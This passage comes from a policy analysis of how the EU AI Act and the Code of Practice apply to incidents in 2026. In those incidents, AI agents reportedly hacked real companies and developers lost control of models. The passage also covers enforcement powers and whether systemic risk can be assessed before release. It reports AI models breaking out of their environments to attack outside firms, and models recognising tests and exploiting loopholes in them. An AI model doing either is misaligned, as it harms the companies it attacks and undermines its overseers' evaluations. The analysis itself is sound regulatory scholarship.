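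The Commission's case is stronger if a released model took part. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, report that OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The Next Web described Sol in July as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, tests on it were not "prior to" its release and the exemption would not cover them. But OpenAI found that the main driver was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, so it could argue that Sol's part was too small to matter.

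The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. The unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, but it would be too weak a basis for concluding that a model on the EU market was involved.

On the present text, the narrow reading is more convincing for a model that no one outside the company could use, and the broad reading is more convincing for Sol. Even on the broad reading, the Commission would have to show which duty OpenAI breached. OpenAI's duty to keep a released model and its infrastructure secure, or to assess the risk of losing control of the model, seems a more promising basis for a case than the reporting duty, which depends on whether the break-in was a "serious incident". Both companies have signed the Code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity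 breaches, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes.

The gap is structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or separate guidance, how companies should report serious incidents in such tests, and notes that aviation authorities investigate accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Arnold and Llerena found that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the incident under the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois either.

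### The Commission's powers over models

Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under the duties on models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to comply or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Articles 88 to 94 give it these powers, and Article 101 provides for fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

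The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers, even if it never proves that the company mishandled a risk.

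The summer incidents happened before the Commission's power to fine took effect. The Commission probably could not fine a company for a breach that had ended by then. A continuing failure, such as security that was still inadequate in September, would be easier to punish.

The Omnibus added separate powers over AI *systems* in Articles 75a to 75d, which reports sometimes confuse with the powers over models in Articles 88 to 94. The new powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. For these, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Articles 88 to 94 give it no comparable right to enter a model developer's offices. The new powers would probably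 add little in the summer cases, because most of the duties that might be relevant to an escaped agent apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, which the European Commission calls its first tool of choice. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters story from 1 August, reported that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the incidents. Formal requests for information came next, but sources give different dates for them.

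*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received information requests. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) dates the Commission's statement about the requests to 1 September. Stanciuc reports that the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

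Part of the confusion is that there were two sets of requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, explains that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright, while selected developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the security requests left out some developers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out and received requests only later, which would fit the October date. Or they may have received theirs in August, and October may only be when Euronews named them. Either way, the first requests had gone out by 26 August.

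The security requests covered how developers protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or other AI systems. They also covered how developers monitor use after release, what access outside evaluators get, and whether developers act on the evaluators' recommendations. In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen said one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Euronews, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

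Virkkunen gave that speech to the 60-member scientific panel. The European Commission had called a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. Euronews reported that the experts were concerned that security at leading developers is inadequate and that some incidents may go unreported. If incidents do go unreported, the Commission cannot judge how well the reporting duty works by counting the reports it receives.

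On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission has not announced a fine or a finding that either company broke the Act.

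## Can systemic risk be assessed before a model is in use?

If the Commission investigates OpenAI or Anthropic, it may have to judge whether the company's pre-release assessment was good enough. Technology companies, civil society groups and academics disagree about how good such an assessment can be. Companies complain that the Code of Practice requires more than the Act does, that it costs too much, and that it requires developers to predict uses they can't foresee. They often make these complaints together, but only the last concerns whether risk can be assessed before release.

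### Does the Code demand more than the Act?

Meta gave this as a reason for refusing to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, had made the same complaint on the day the Code came out.

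Microsoft, which later signed the Code, had set out the argument in more detail. Its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* points out that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but lets them choose between internal and external testing. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage rather than require the use of outside evaluators, and only where a model poses additional risks compared with existing models, its provider lacks the expertise to evaluate it, and qualified evaluators are available. Microsoft sent this paper to Germany's economics ministry in April 2025, two months after a paper on the previous draft, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), its entry in the German parliament's lobby register.

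Microsoft is right about the Act, since Recital 114 allows internal or external testing. The Code's drafters kept the requirement to use outside evaluators, but a company is exempt if it finds nobody qualified or if its model is similarly safe to an existing one. These exceptions resemble two of Microsoft's conditions. Microsoft also objected to reporting near misses, and the final Code does not require companies to report a near miss alone.

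The complaint is weaker as a reason for refusing the Code altogether, because refusing also leaves Meta with the kind of legal uncertainty it was worried about. If Meta releases a model with systemic risk, Article 55 still applies, and Meta must convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate without an agreed standard to point to.

### Does it cost too much?

In early July 2025, the chief executives of leading European companies called for a two-year pause, citing the Act's complexity and its effect on competitiveness, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported that Google signed the Code but remained concerned about trade secrets and "steps that slow approvals". *Joint Industry Statement* (2025), from trade associations including CCIA Europe and Allied for Startups, had warned that the draft could deter companies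 from taking part, but most of the leading American developers signed the final version.

Experts' time is probably a bigger problem than money. A company that can spend tens of millions on a training run can usually pay for tests, but few people can design a good test for weapons or cyber risks. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected that reporting every six months would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents. The final Code kept six-monthly updates for the most capable models.

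EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, and Mougan and colleagues turn this principle into three conditions for evaluations:

- *Suitable.* The evaluation reveals enough about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- *Necessary.* No less burdensome evaluation is equally informative.
- *Balanced.* The burden does not clearly outweigh the information gained.

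They apply these conditions to HonestCyberEval, the cheap cyber test with hints, and to two more demanding tests. BountyBench is closer to what real security experts do but takes effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. None of the three is redundant, because each can provide information that the others cannot provide as cheaply.

Their idea of burden includes intrusiveness, which is at issue in a more recent dispute. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) criticises draft rules that it says would give the Commission unlimited access to models, including their source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Under the necessity condition, the Commission should not demand the weights if it could learn as much by testing the model through an ordinary interface. But there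 is no common scale for information and burden, so a company and a regulator could both apply the three conditions honestly and still disagree.

### Can a developer foresee how people will use its model?

In its February 2025 paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to remove a duty to evaluate models for all existing and future deployment scenarios relevant to a risk. In April, it asked them to take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends heavily on the product a company builds around a model, which makes it especially difficult to measure in the model alone. It added that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques.

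OpenAI moved in a similar direction that month. It removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangerous capabilities it tests for before release, and chose to handle the risk through usage rules and monitoring instead. OpenAI later signed the Code, so it must still assess manipulation before it releases a model with systemic risk in the EU.

Monitoring can reveal real campaigns that no tester thought of. But it works only after a campaign has started, and only on accounts OpenAI can see. If someone runs a campaign in the last week before an election, the vote may be over before OpenAI bans the accounts. The prohibition in Article 5 has a similar limit, because it lets authorities punish manipulation but provides no measure of how persuasive a new model is.

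Microsoft's claim about measurement is partly right. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows that a developer can test for manipulation, although its uneven results support Microsoft's view that context matters. But the Act does not expect developers to predict everything, because its definition of systemic risk covers actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects. A developer can easily foresee that a political consultancy might use a chatbot to sway voters.

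Other risks are much harder to predict because they depend on more than one model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes four ways in which systemic risk can arise:

- One widely used model has a fault that spreads to hundreds of products.
- Several models fail in the same way, for example because they share training data, and financial firms that rely on them all sell at once.
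- A model and an online platform make each other's effects worse. The paper's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on X.
- An institution such as a police force builds a model into its decisions and entrenches the model's biases.

A developer can look for faults in its own model before release. For example, xAI could have tested what images Grok would produce. But a developer can't test how its model will interact with competitors' models or with a police force's procedures. These interactions support the industry's complaint better than manipulation does, but the paper concludes instead that assessments should be broadened to cover collective harms.

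### Did the Code make fundamental rights optional?

Companies wanted to shorten the list of risks, but civil society groups wanted to add to it. In March 2025, organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe signed *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen about the third draft. The draft had moved risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to a list for "potential consideration". The letter warned that companies could choose whether to look for these risks. Outside evaluators might miss them too, because they would test only for risks the company had identified.

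Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested that assessing various risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The letter responds to three arguments for the change. One was that the Code should build on safety frameworks that companies already use. The signatories reply that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited fail to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Another was that risks to rights arise in products rather than models. They reply that the Act gives model providers their own duties, regardless of other companies' duties, and that training and fine-tuning can create these risks. The point about training is convincing for bias, which a model can learn from its training data.

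The letter's reply to the third argument, that systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities, is less convincing. It cites Article 51, under which a model can also qualify because it has an equivalent impact. But Article 51 only determines which models the duties cover. Which risks count depends on the definition of systemic risk, which does tie them to high-impact capabilities. The definition also names fundamental rights, however, so a code that ignored them would have been hard to defend.

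The final Code is a compromise. Companies must look for risks to fundamental rights, but may still conclude that none of them is systemic. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the final text secured important provisions on fundamental rights. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, he and other members of Parliament also alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment.

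One defence of this compromise is that few validated tests exist for risks to rights, though this defence is stronger for some rights than for others. Microsoft had argued that the compulsory list should contain only risks that developers can assess in the model itself, and it is hard to imagine a test of a model's effect on the right to a fair trial.

### What existing benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* examined 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand according to which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies each one tests. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the full set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

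| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The study also links 88.2% of the questions to harmful manipulation, but that figure is misleading because it includes every question about bias or "hallucination", meaning a tendency to state falsehoods. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Only 0.3% of all the questions directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception.

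The zeros do not mean that no tests exist, because the study left out specialised tests, such as the three cyber evaluations above, and confidential tests by outside evaluators. The study does show that a company can't use scores on popular benchmarks to demonstrate compliance.

The table also weakens the claim that rights are too hard to test. The Code requires companies to assess loss of control, which these benchmarks hardly test for, but lets them decide whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk, even though tens of thousands of questions test for it. However, about 96% of those questions come from a single benchmark, BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western perspective and does little to test how characteristics such as race and gender interact.

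Even a well-designed test can give misleading results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. It finds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore release a model without discovering a dangerous capability.

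### From test results to a risk estimate

A test measures what a model can do, but the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the EU has never presented a method for calculating this risk. Their paper is about how the Act classifies AI systems, but most of their criticism also applies to models, because the Code requires estimates of probability and severity for them too. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, also find that regulations prescribe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but offer too little practical guidance.

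The probability depends on what the company counts. Suppose that a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in any conversation, and that it has a million independent conversations a year. The chance of at least one serious harm that year is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The company could truthfully report a probability of 0.0001% per conversation or 63% per year. If the harm has never happened, a company that only counts past cases can report zero, which gives it a reason to collect less data.

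Different kinds of harm have no common unit of severity, because money is a poor measure of lost privacy or free speech. Multiplying probability by severity can also hide the risk of disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death, but few people would treat the two alike.

Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" to choose whichever method gives the most convenient answer. They suggest estimating probability in several ways, and argue that the Act implies judging severity before probability. They worry mainly that companies will use a low estimate to keep a system out of the high-risk category. This is harder with models, since training compute usually determines whether the systemic-risk duties apply. But a developer could still pick the method that makes a risk look acceptable, even if it has set its criteria in advance.

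### What a laboratory trial adds

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models were already outperforming experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this ability helps people in a laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience.

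All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants in both groups worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

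The models may still have helped. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few for a more precise estimate.

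The trial also revealed problems that written questions would miss. When participants tried to copy and assemble DNA, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Benchmark scores alone would have led assessors to expect a larger effect on novices than the trial found. A model that detects it is being tested could instead make the risk look smaller than it is.

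Such trials take a lot of work. Each participant had 39 sessions of four hours, or nearly 24,000 hours for the whole group if everyone had attended every session. The researchers also needed a fully equipped biosafety laboratory. They published the results six months after the last session, by which time developers had released newer models. The finding applies to models from mid-2025 and is not evidence that today's much stronger models are safe.

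A developer can't repeat a trial like this for every release, and under the Code, 20 business days count as enough for most evaluations. An occasional trial could still show which of the cheaper tests predict what people can do in practice. Relying on monitoring instead would be reckless for biological weapons, because the first sign of a mistake could be an attack.

### Does knowing the use make assessment easier?

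Unknown uses may not be the main obstacle to assessing risk, because many organisations also struggle to assess high-risk systems that have one stated purpose. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts in areas such as employment, education and public benefits for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that many of these organisations did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. They tended to concentrate on data protection and paid less attention to other rights.

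This may improve, since Article 27 does not apply until December 2027 and few organisations have had to do the assessments it requires. An organisation that knows how a system will be used can also make checks that a model developer cannot. The bank in the earlier example knows who applies for its loans and can check whether accepted applicants with short credit histories repay as often as others. But it still has to decide how large a difference in rejection rates is acceptable, and Article 27 gives it no method for that.
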